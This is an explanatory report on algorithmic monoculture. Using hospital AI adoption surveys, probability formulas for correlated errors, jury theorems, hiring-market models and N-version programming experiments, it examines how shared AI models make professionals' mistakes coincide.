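Among American hospitals with predictive AI, 74 percent got at least some of it from the company that supplies their record system. For generative AI, the figure was 61 percent. In each case, that is roughly half of all American hospitals.

A few companies supply most hospitals' electronic health record systems. The market leader, Epic, had 43.7 percent of acute care hospitals and 56.9 percent of acute care beds in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Epic, Oracle Health and Meditech together had about 80 percent of hospitals.

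Hospitals that adopted generative AI early were even more concentrated among a few vendors than hospitals overall. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 48.8 percent of hospitals using Epic had generative AI integrated with their health records in 2024, compared with 15.6 percent of those using Oracle. Combined with each vendor's share of hospitals, these figures imply that about four in five hospitals with integrated generative AI that year used Epic. Some of them may have used other companies' AI tools, which can also work inside Epic's software.

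Concentration also depends on the task, as these 2025 figures from Richwine and colleagues show.

| Task | Hospitals using AI for it | Where those hospitals get it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting medical images | 55% | 73% only from sources other than the record vendor |
| Clinical decision support | 54% | 41% from both the record vendor and other sources |
| Writing messages to patients | 42% | 77% only from the record vendor |
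| Writing discharge summaries | 34% | 67% only from the record vendor |
| Chatbots for patients | 32% | 83% only from sources other than the record vendor |

We can therefore infer little from Epic's dominance about the radiologist in the rib tumour example, whose hospital most likely bought its scan-reading software from another vendor. The survey doesn't show whether hospitals that buy elsewhere use one popular product or fifty different ones.

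AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, found that 62.6 percent of hospitals using Epic had adopted one by June 2025. Three of the 12 products in Epic's marketplace made up more than 80 percent of installations. These figures may overstate use, because Yang and Graetz counted every hospital in a chain as having a tool if the chain had bought it or was still installing it. Scribes could also spread errors through patients' charts. If a scribe regularly leaves out a certain kind of remark and the doctor doesn't restore it, every colleague who later reads the chart starts from the same incomplete account.

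The hospital survey can't show whether hospitals share a base model. Its questionnaire listed ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google Gemini and Nuance DAX Copilot as examples of a single category, so hospitals using any of them ticked the same box. Hospitals also reported who had developed their tools. About half of those with AI said they had developed some themselves, but Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means adapting commercial models, for instance by writing instructions for them. Three hospitals could therefore truthfully give different answers, one naming its record vendor, another an outside company and the third its own staff, while all using the same base model.

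These surveys can also miss AI tools that doctors use on their own. They went to chief executives, who were asked to pass them to whoever knew most about the hospital's technology. At Mount Sinai, that person might not have known about the chatbot that a third of the doctors were using. Surveys of doctors can miss AI that the hospital uses, because a doctor may not realise that a risk score on the patient's chart comes from AI.

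### Rival brands in law

Counting brands can also overstate how many different models lawyers use. Early versions of two competing legal assistants, Harvey and CoCounsel, both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so a survey that asked law firms only for their supplier would not have shown that the two products shared a base model.

Lawyers also shared sources long before chatbots. American lawyers have traditionally researched cases on Westlaw or LexisNexis, whose owners now also sell AI assistants. Each platform's editors write their own case summaries, so checking one platform's summary against the other's could expose an editor's mistake, even if both platforms' assistants used the same base model.

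### Consulting a tool and following it

Adoption figures show that practitioners consult AI, but not whether they follow its advice. Bagla and colleagues didn't record whether their respondents did. Of the 36 who used AI, 31 sometimes asked it for possible diagnoses, and the same number asked about tests or treatments. But for each of these tasks, 25 of the 36 used it no more than a quarter of the time.

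Bagla and colleagues didn't specify whether "a quarter of the time" meant a quarter of all patients or a quarter of those for whom the task arose. They point out that someone who answered "rarely" might be using AI for nearly every complex case and for nobody else. Even infrequent use could therefore lead to shared errors. If a doctor and her colleagues consult a chatbot only about the hardest tenth of their patients, they may all be getting the same advice on the patients who most need a second opinion.

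Lohr describes a night shift at Mount Sinai when a patient arrived with puzzling symptoms. Within seconds, a resident and two medical students were all consulting OpenEvidence. If all three had suggested the same diagnosis, the senior doctor would not have known how many had reached it independently.

None of these surveys shows a profession making most of its decisions with one model, so none shows a monoculture, even in the looser sense. American doctors come closest when they look up what to do for a particular patient. One product for this has reached perhaps two thirds of them within a few years, but most still consult other references and, as far as anyone has measured, use the chatbot for a minority of their work.

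## Probability theory: what correlation does to second opinions and worst cases

When each patient gets a single opinion, correlation between doctors' errors does not change the expected number of mistakes. Suppose a million patients each see one doctor, and each doctor has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. On average, 50,000 patients will get a wrong answer whether the doctors err independently or all copy one model, because the expected total is the sum of the individual chances of error, even when the errors are related. If the doctors would have been wrong 10 percent of the time without the model, copying it halves the expected number of errors.

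So only accuracy matters to a patient who sees one doctor once. Correlation matters when a patient has a second chance of a correct diagnosis, or when somebody has to plan for bad years as well as average ones.

### Second opinions

Let p be the chance that a reader gets a case wrong. If two readers err independently, the chance that both are wrong is p × p. If their errors tend to coincide, the chance is higher by an amount called the covariance. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* writes the chance that two tests both miss a disease in just this way, as the product of their miss rates plus a covariance. For two readers with the same error rate, the covariance is the error correlation ρ multiplied by p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single right-or-wrong judgment. This gives the double-error formula:

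P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The formula reduces to p² when ρ is 0 and to p when ρ is 1, because then one reader is wrong exactly when the other is.

If two radiologists each miss 10 percent of tumours when working alone, and their errors are independent, they will both miss the same 1 percent. If they instead copy a model that misses 5 percent, each radiologist will miss half as many tumours as before, but they will both miss the same 5 percent, which is five times as many as when their errors were independent.

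The radiologists could use the model without losing this much if they sometimes disagreed with it. With an error rate of 5 percent, the formula gives a double-miss rate of 1 percent, the same as the unaided pair's, when ρ is about 0.16. At higher correlations, the pair with the model misses more tumours than the unaided pair, even though each radiologist misses fewer.

That comparison understates how often two unaided radiologists miss the same tumour, because some tumours are hard for everyone to see. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, an illustrative figure, both radiologists miss the same 2.8 percent of tumours, and the break-even correlation for the pair with the model rises to about 0.54.

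By the same formula, a second reader correctly judges a fraction (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the cases that the first gets wrong. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in laboratory testing, where a second test that depends positively on the first detects fewer of the infections the first missed than an independent test would. The table applies these formulas to two readers who are each wrong 5 percent of the time. The last column assumes a question with two answers that are equally likely beforehand.

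| Error correlation (ρ) | Both readers wrong | Share of one reader's errors that the other catches | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% | 0.28% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 76% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 47.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 4.1% | 19% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |

These are best-case figures for double reading. When two readers disagree, someone still has to work out which of them is right.

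A radiologist who copies the model may get more help from a less accurate colleague who works unaided than from one who also copies it. If the model misses 5 percent of tumours and the unaided colleague independently misses 10 percent, both miss only 0.5 percent. Their errors would probably be somewhat correlated. In a test of whether people and AI models could spot fabricated legal evidence, *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models. At a correlation of 0.3, the pair would both miss about 2.5 percent of tumours, half as many as two radiologists who copy the model.

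Doctors can also recover independence by using a different kind of test. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that two tests can count as independent only if they rest on different biology, as a tissue examination and a genetic test do. A biopsy is therefore a better check on a doubtful scan than rereading it with the same software. But a doctor orders a biopsy only after something raises suspicion, and the usual reason for suspicion is gone if the model has cleared the scan.

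Independence also produces more false alarms when a hospital investigates every tumour that either reader reports. Suppose each reader wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy patients. Independent readers would send 19 percent of healthy patients for further tests, while readers who copied one model would send only 10 percent. A hospital that compared the two arrangements by false alarms alone would therefore prefer readers who copied the model.

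### What agreement is worth

Patients and courts often treat agreement between experts as evidence that they are right. The last column of the table shows how quickly that evidence weakens as the experts' errors become correlated. One reader's answer has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If an independent reader agrees, the chance falls to 0.28 percent. At a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 2.8 percent, and if both readers copied the same model it stays at 5 percent.

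Correlation also makes agreement more common and less informative. Two independent readers who each have a 5 percent error rate agree on 90.5 percent of yes-or-no questions, while two readers who copy the same model agree on all of them. A hospital that monitored quality by counting disagreements between its radiologists would therefore see an apparent improvement when they all began copying the model, even if the model was no more accurate than they had been.

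Independent second opinions have an even greater advantage over correlated ones when a question has many possible answers, because two mistaken doctors may then name different diseases. Suppose each doctor is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, and each mistake is equally likely to be any of ten plausible wrong diagnoses. Both are wrong in 1 percent of cases, but they give the same wrong diagnosis in only 0.1 percent. In the other 0.9 percent they disagree, so the patient can tell that at least one of them is wrong. Two doctors who copy the same model would always agree, so the patient would never get that warning.

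More agreement should sometimes make an observer less confident. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, give the example of witnesses at a police line-up. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out the suspect 52 percent of the time if he is guilty and about 13 percent of the time if he is innocent. But the police have a 1 percent chance of running the line-up badly, perhaps by surrounding the suspect with people who don't fit the description. In that case, each witness has a 90 percent chance of picking him whether or not he is guilty.

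If a suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and there is a 1 percent chance that the line-up is biased, three witnesses who all pick him make his guilt about 94 percent likely. With thirteen unanimous witnesses, the figure falls to about 52 percent. Nearly half the witnesses at a fair line-up would fail to recognise even a guilty man, so thirteen matching identifications almost never occur, whereas a biased line-up produces them about a quarter of the time. With that 1 percent chance of bias, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 percent likely. Gunn and colleagues note that under ancient Jewish law, a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn him.

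Unanimity among radiologists can be suspicious in the same way. If a hundred of them each had an independent 95 percent chance of reading a scan correctly, all hundred would be right less than 1 percent of the time. A hundred identical reports therefore suggest a common source, unless the scan is easy to read. Unlike in the line-up, though, a good model is still informative. An observer who learns that all hundred radiologists copied it should trust their reading as much as a single reading from the model, rather than treat it as a coin toss.

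### Panels and whole professions

The classic argument for consulting many people is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it applies when a group decides between two answers by majority vote, each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their votes are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. For example, if each doctor is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right 97.2 percent of the time in a group of three and 99.9 percent in a group of nine.

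Voters who are kept apart are not necessarily independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but common causes such as shared evidence or training still make the votes correlate. Two radiologists who have never met will err together if they rely on the same model.

Voting can make matters worse on the cases that a shared model gets wrong. In the rib tumour case, suppose that a radiologist who has seen the model's output still reports the tumour 30 percent of the time. A majority of nine such radiologists would report it only about 10 percent of the time, so the patient would do better with one radiologist than with a panel. Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be right more often than not, and radiologists who are excellent on average may still fall short of that on the kind of case where the model misleads them.

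Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that shared evidence limits how accurate a group can become. As the jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, rather than certainty. If the jurors' only evidence were the output of a model that is right 95 percent of the time, even ten million of them could not exceed 95 percent accuracy. Radiologists also see the scan, so their limit depends on how often the scan and the model's marks together would mislead an ideal reader. Radiologists working without the model have a limit too, because they all look at the same scan.

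A simple formula measures how much information a correlated group carries. For n opinions whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the effective number of opinions is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula is based on the variance of the group's average error. Averaging n independent opinions divides the variance of a single opinion's error by n, but averaging correlated ones divides it only by the effective number of opinions, which cannot exceed 1/ρ however large the group is.

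| Number of opinions | Effective number at ρ = 0.2 | At ρ = 0.5 | At ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

Even when their errors have a correlation of only 0.2, ten thousand radiologists provide no more information about a scan than five independent ones. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found more generally that the upper limits on what dependent sources can contribute tend to be surprisingly low.

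Tests on panels of AI models support the theory. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from the other or contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right on 72 percent of the items, while independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators, which is a debatable standard for ambiguous sentences.

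Copies of one model can make different mistakes because their output is partly random. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 among ten copies of a small model, which made them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using forty copies made almost no difference. Two doctors who put the same question to the same chatbot may therefore get different answers, but asking more doctors to do so would add very little.

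The effective number is a rough guide because it depends on what is being measured. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth about two votes when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The same models were worth 4.2 to 6.5 people when measured by the variety of ways they departed from human opinion. An average correlation can also hide the cases that matter most. For example, a profession whose errors correlate only weakly overall may still miss nearly every tumour that lies against a rib.

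Modest correlation has its largest effect on the chance that everybody is wrong at once. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels whose members are each right 70 percent of the time. Fourteen independent advisers would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions. When the simulation correlates the hidden scores that determine who errs, the rate rises to about once in 2,000 at a correlation of 0.2 and once in 66 at 0.5. (A correlation between hidden scores is not the same quantity as ρ, so these figures don't carry over directly to the tables above.)

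### Average years and bad years

A second opinion is less useful when the two doctors tend to err on the same patients. Errors can also be correlated across different patients, which makes the worst case for the whole profession more severe even if nobody seeks a second opinion.

Consider again a million cases, each with a 5 percent chance of error. If the errors are independent, the total will be close to 50,000, with a standard deviation of about 218. Even 51,000 errors would be extremely unlikely. Now suppose that the cases fall into 20 equally common types, and that everyone follows a model that gets each type either entirely right or entirely wrong, with a 5 percent chance of getting it wrong. The expected total is still 50,000, but errors now come in blocks of 50,000.

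The table compares these two situations with one in which the profession divides its cases equally among four models whose faults are unrelated.

| | Independent errors | One shared model | Four unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 218 | about 48,700 | about 24,400 |
| Chance of no errors at all | practically zero | 36% | 1.7% |
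| Chance of at least 150,000 errors | practically zero | 7.5% | 0.06% |

A perfect year and a disastrous year are both more likely with the shared model than with the alternatives. Someone who cares only about the total number of injured patients over many years has no reason to prefer any column to another. An insurer does, because although its average payout would be the same in each case, with one shared model it would need enough in reserve to cover three times the expected claims. A health service might cope with 50,000 extra patients but not with 150,000 who all need the same scarce treatment.

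The four-model column shows what model diversity could achieve, but only if the models fail on different types of case. Products built on the same base model may fail on the same types.

The example also overstates the danger in one respect. Once engineers have built a model, its faults don't change, and the 5 percent chance for each type describes what people don't yet know about it. If developers tested the model on a few hundred cases of every type, they would soon learn which types it got wrong, and a total of 150,000 would no longer be a surprise. The remaining danger is what testing misses, such as a type of case that was absent from the test data, an error in the answers used to mark the test, or a fault introduced by a later update.

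### When a shared model is still the better choice

How much a profession loses by giving up independent judgment depends on how often it uses second opinions to catch mistakes. Suppose unaided doctors err in 10 percent of cases, their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and a second reading corrects every mistake that only one of the two doctors makes. Errors then remain in 2.8 percent of cases if every case gets a second reading, and in 10 percent if none does. If all doctors instead copy a model with a 5 percent error rate, errors remain in 5 percent of cases with or without a second reading. Copying the model therefore leaves fewer errors unless more than about 69 percent of cases would otherwise get an independent second reading.

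Few professions check much of their work twice. For most decisions, a model that halves the error rate would reduce the number of uncorrected mistakes even if everyone copied it blindly. Practices that already rely on a second check, such as screening programmes where two people read each scan, have the most to lose.

A sufficiently accurate model outperforms even universal double reading. In the same example, it would have to err in fewer than 2.8 percent of cases, or fewer than 1 percent if the unaided doctors' errors were independent. A shared model can also combine many different algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan argue that such a combination can match or beat the accuracy of a field that uses the algorithms separately, though they doubt that this is always practical. Practitioners who all relied on it would still share the same errors, but they might make far fewer.

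A shared error also takes only one update to correct once someone finds it. When cases get no second reading, this gives the shared model a clear advantage over equally accurate independent doctors. At a 5 percent error rate and a million cases a year, either the model or the doctors as a group would make 500,000 errors over ten years. But if all the model's errors came from one fault and the supplier fixed it after two years, the model would make only 100,000.

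Second readings change that calculation. Independent doctors with a 5 percent error rate would let only 2,500 errors a year past a second reader, or 25,000 over ten years. The shared model makes 25,000 errors in six months, so the supplier would have to find and fix the fault within that time to do no more harm than the doctors would in ten years. If the doctors' errors correlated at 0.2, the supplier would have nearly two and a half years. Either deadline could be hard to meet for a slow-growing cancer.

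Both deadlines also depend on the update working. Someone has to trace the pattern of errors to the model, and the supplier has to correct the model without breaking anything else. A faulty update would spread as fast as a good one, and doctors who copied the model would have no independent readings to check it against.

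## Economic models: when one shared algorithm makes collective decisions worse

When each patient sees only one doctor, a more accurate shared model lowers the expected number of errors, however many doctors rely on it. This assumes that one doctor's decision doesn't affect the next doctor's options. In hiring, it does, because once one firm has hired a candidate, no other firm can. Economic models of hiring show that in this situation a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions, even if it is more accurate than each human judgment it replaces.

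### Two firms and one algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing an algorithm can make collective decisions worse in a model where two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. A firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or use a ranking from an outside algorithm. The two recruiters err independently. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

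Suppose three candidates are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. These figures come from the Mallows model, a standard formula in which each extra pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

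| This firm uses | If the other firm uses its recruiter | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| The algorithm | 0.641 | 0.619 |

Each firm gets a better hire on average by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and end up with 0.619, slightly less than the 0.621 they would have had if neither had.

The hiring order explains the loss. When both firms switch to the algorithm, the average value of the first firm's hire rises from 0.714 to 0.739, but the average value of the second firm's hire falls slightly more, from 0.527 to 0.500. The second firm has to take the next candidate on a ranking that may already have put the wrong person first. A recruiter who ranked the candidates independently might have spotted someone the algorithm undervalued.

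Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the result for any method of ranking that meets two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking is worth more on average than the runner-up in the same ranking. A firm hiring second therefore does better with a fresh ranking than with its rival's.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** A firm hiring second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, which is more likely to leave the best candidate available.

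If both conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though sharing it leaves them jointly worse off. The range of accuracy where this happens can be narrow. In the three-candidate example, the loss occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 percent of the time. If the algorithm is less accurate than that, at least one firm has reason to keep its recruiter, and if it is more accurate, both firms gain by sharing it.

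The Mallows model always meets the conditions, but some other standard models don't. In one of them, Plackett-Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small. One example shows a loss of about 4 percent, and in another, with three firms, the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. Losses in their model can be larger when a bad hire can cost a firm more than the person produces. In some of those cases, a shared algorithm turns an overall gain into an overall loss.

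### Many firms and many applicants

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) found a much larger effect in a market with many firms. The number of jobs is fixed and smaller than the number of applicants. Each firm makes offers to everyone whose estimated value exceeds a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. If the firms share one estimate of each applicant, her result at every firm depends on that estimate. If they judge independently, she gets a job if at least one firm rates her above the cutoff.

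As the number of firms grows, firms that judge applicants independently end up hiring almost only the best ones, however unreliable each firm's judgment is. An applicant's highest rating is her true value plus the largest error any firm made in her favour. With enough firms, that largest error is about the same for every applicant, so ranking applicants by their highest rating puts them in nearly the right order.

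This works only if very large errors are rare enough, as they are when errors follow a bell curve. In *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) proved that if evaluators occasionally make enormous misjudgments, hiring approaches a lottery as the number of firms grows, because the largest error varies so much between applicants that it outweighs their true values. Even in theory, then, independent judgment doesn't guarantee good collective decisions. They also simulated an intermediate case, with 2,000 students competing for 1,000 college places, and found that adding more colleges made little difference.

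Applicants have some reasons to prefer a shared algorithm. Anyone who passes one firm's cutoff passes every firm's, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. But some strong applicants get no job, even though they would almost certainly have been hired if the firms had evaluated them independently.

### Why the loss may be limited

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that these results make a strong case against shared algorithms. They point out that human judgments were never independent. Recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with non-native accents. Different hiring algorithms also often learn from overlapping data. The more errors evaluators already share, the less independence a firm gives up by adopting the common algorithm.

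They also object that Peng and Garg's firms cannot choose whether to share the algorithm. A firm that can choose will keep its own recruiter whenever that gets it a better hire. In the three-candidate example, suppose the algorithm puts the best candidate first only 58.7 percent of the time. If one firm uses it, the other does better with its own recruiter (0.617) than with the algorithm (0.614). The firms therefore use different methods, and their two hires are worth 1.248 in total, more than if both used recruiters (1.241) or both used the algorithm (1.227).

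In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) calculate how much firms can lose when each chooses its own ranking method. (Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the two-firm model, is a different person.) Their model allows any number of firms and any mixture of private and shared rankings. They prove that the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice as much as a stable outcome, in which no firm can gain by changing its method alone.

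The proof compares the people firms would hire under the best arrangement with those they hire in the stable outcome. In the stable outcome, rivals hiring earlier may have already taken the person a firm would have hired under the best arrangement. If the people already taken account for at least half of the best arrangement's value, the stable outcome includes that half. Otherwise, more than half of the value was still available, and firms could have obtained at least that much by switching individually to the methods they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm can gain by switching, firms must already be obtaining at least that much.

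A limit of two still allows firms to lose half the possible value, although Hedden and Raghavan expect the loss to be much smaller outside contrived cases. The limit also assumes that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. Biased advice can violate this assumption. If the right order can be as little as half as likely as the wrong one, the limit proved by Kleinberg and colleagues rises from two to five. With no restriction on bias, the possible loss grows with the number of firms. A model that nearly always mistakes rib tumours for bone has this kind of bias, so the guarantee is weakest for the shared errors that a profession most needs to worry about.

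### Pooling many judgments in one algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan's third reply is that a shared algorithm can itself combine many independent judgments. They tested this in a simulation with 1,000 candidates, whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate of a candidate's value had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version all firms shared a single estimate, in another each firm made its own, and in a third all firms shared the average of their separate estimates.

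Across 1,000 runs for each number of firms, the firms that shared the average hired the best people. Independent firms did slightly worse, and firms that shared a single estimate did noticeably worse. Averaging 25 independent estimates cuts the typical error from 0.5 to 0.1, and every firm that shares the average benefits from this, while an independent firm sees only its own estimate.

Hedden and Raghavan question whether anyone would build such a system. To pool recruiters' judgments, a developer would have to ask every recruiter about the candidates, which might defeat the purpose of the algorithm. Combining existing algorithms can also be expensive. If one uses a personality test and another uses social media posts, collecting both kinds of data may cost more than the extra accuracy is worth. Running several AI models on the same scan would be far cheaper than asking several radiologists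 to read it, but it would help only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

### Why patients are unlike job candidates

Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work, and the results about rankings don't apply well to it. In the two-firm model, the loss arises because the second firm can't hire the person the first firm has already hired. Patients don't compete for a correct diagnosis in this way. A model that helps one radiologist recognise a tumour can help ten thousand others do the same. The hiring models may be more relevant when patients compete for something scarce, such as a donor organ.

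Peng and Garg's result also applies poorly to second opinions, because it depends on one favourable judgment being enough. That makes sense for a job applicant, who needs only one offer. A patient who visits surgeons until one agrees to operate follows the same rule, but the surgeon who agrees may be the one most mistaken about her.

### The treatment that nobody tries

A shared algorithm could do more harm in medicine by stopping doctors from learning which treatments work. Froomkin and colleagues give the example of an AI system that always recommends a drug for a certain type of cancer. Doctors who follow it never collect new data on radiation, so they can't find out whether radiation would be better for some patients.

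Suppose radiation cures 65 percent of these patients and the drug cures 60 percent, but by chance the early records show 13 cures in 20 patients for the drug and 11 in 20 for radiation. A system that always recommends the treatment with the better record will choose the drug. As more patients take it, its recorded cure rate settles near 60 percent, which is still above the 55 percent recorded for radiation. The system never corrects its estimate for radiation, because nobody receives radiation any more.

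Hedden and Raghavan consider this failure to explore perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They model people who repeatedly choose whichever of two options has the better record so far. In the monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results, while in the polyculture, separate groups see only their own results and a few early ones that everyone shares. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, an observer who later examines all the records is more likely to misidentify the better option under monoculture.

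Separate groups do better because chance affects each group's results independently. In the cancer example, four failures in a row at the start would lower the drug's recorded cure rate in one group to 54 percent. That group would switch to radiation and probably discover that it works better. If each group has a 20 percent chance of settling permanently on the worse treatment, three independent groups have a 0.8 percent chance of all doing so.

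This result applies better to medicine than to hiring. It assumes that anyone can choose either option regardless of what others have chosen. Every patient can receive the same drug, but firms can't all hire the same person, so some have to try lower-ranked candidates.

However, the theorem is about shared information, and doctors shared much of it before AI. Those who read the same journals and follow the same guidelines already resemble the model's monoculture. Separate groups also help future patients more than current ones, because patients in a group that has settled on the drug continue to receive the worse treatment until someone combines the records.

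A shared system can explore too. Hedden and Raghavan note that Google and Netflix deliberately show some results they rate lower, to learn whether the ratings are wrong. Even without doing this, a system may learn enough if its users have varied preferences or some of them ignore its advice. But a medical system that explored deliberately would sometimes recommend a treatment that looked worse on current evidence, to benefit later patients. Clinical trials do this openly and with patients' consent. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that doctors faced the problem before AI, since it can be unethical to put patients with a deadly disease in a control group.

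### How liability could weaken the correction

Hedden and Raghavan's argument from market choice depends on firms leaving the common algorithm when they can do better without it. Firms have a reason to do so, because a firm that finds an overlooked candidate keeps the benefit of hiring her. But a radiologist who correctly overrules a model usually earns nothing extra, and if she is wrong, she may face a lawsuit that would have been easier to defend if she had followed it.

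Even a small penalty can remove the incentive to differ. In the example where the algorithm puts the best candidate first 58.7 percent of the time, one firm keeps its recruiter because doing so is worth about 0.0035 more. With a penalty of 0.004 for departing from the algorithm, that firm would adopt the algorithm too. The total value of the two hires would then fall from 1.248 to 1.227, a loss about five times the penalty. The factor-of-two limit would also no longer be guaranteed, because its proof assumes that firms switch whenever they would get a better hire.

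The effect on doctors probably depends on how they depart from the AI's advice. A doctor who orders an extra scan after the model finds nothing takes little legal risk. A doctor who tries radiation when both the AI and her colleagues recommend the drug takes much more, and hers are the results that could show the shared advice is wrong. The size of this effect has to be inferred, because the hiring models do not include malpractice law and the mock-juror experiments did not measure what doctors would do.

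### Training several models to fail on different cases

A developer might also reduce shared errors by training several models and giving them to different hospitals. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines when this can work if all the models have to learn from one dataset. It measures success by how often every model gets the same case wrong.

The answer depends on why the models fail. Training involves random choices, and sometimes these determine whether the finished model misreads a particular scan. Training again on the same data with new random choices can then produce a model that reads it correctly. The researchers prove that this reliably helps if the training method is stable, meaning that with the random choices held fixed, a fresh dataset would seldom change the model's answer. Let q be the chance that one trained model gets a case wrong, and s the chance that a fresh dataset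 would change its answer. If q is below one half, then for most datasets the chance that k models all fail is at most:

(2q + √s)^k

With q at 10 percent and s at 1 percent, four models would all fail together at most 0.81 percent of the time for at least 90 percent of possible datasets. Four models trained on independent datasets would all fail together 0.01 percent of the time.

Retraining can't supply information that the data lack. If the training scans include no tumours against a rib, every model may miss such tumours, regardless of the random choices made in training. The researchers prove that only more independent data can reliably fix these failures. In the worst case, cutting the chance that all the models fail by another factor of ten takes roughly the same amount of extra data each time.

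A developer who can't get more data could split the existing data and train each model on a separate part. Each model may be less accurate, but they can have fewer cases that they all get wrong. This would help patients who get second opinions from hospitals with different models, but those who see only one doctor would be somewhat worse off.

A shared base model limits what any of these methods can achieve. Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot, and every product built on such a model inherits it. Four products built on the same base model then have a 10 percent chance of all failing on those cases. If each had its own independently developed base model, the chance would be 0.01 percent. Real base models are often trained on much of the same data, so buying from four vendors would probably protect a hospital less than the 0.01 percent figure implies.

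## Tests of AI models: whether using several vendors restores independence

A hospital that doubts its AI model can ask a second model from another company. How much this helps depends on whether the two models fail on the same patients. Software engineers faced the same question decades ago, when they tried to make critical programs safer by writing each one several times.

In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. By the 1980s, engineers were using pairs of programs, and comparing their results, to control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

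### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment and then ran on a million more.

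The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and another 17 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one of the California programs failed on all of those cases too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

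About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, some students allowed for only one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line. But programs with the same misconception did not always fail on the same cases. Four programs wrongly treated comparing the cosines of two angles as equivalent to comparing the angles, but only eight times did this cause more than one of them to fail on the same case.

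Knight and Leveson suggested that testing might catch each programmer's individual slips but miss the misconceptions that many programmers share. If so, testing may leave a product with fewer errors, but a larger share of them will also appear in competing products.

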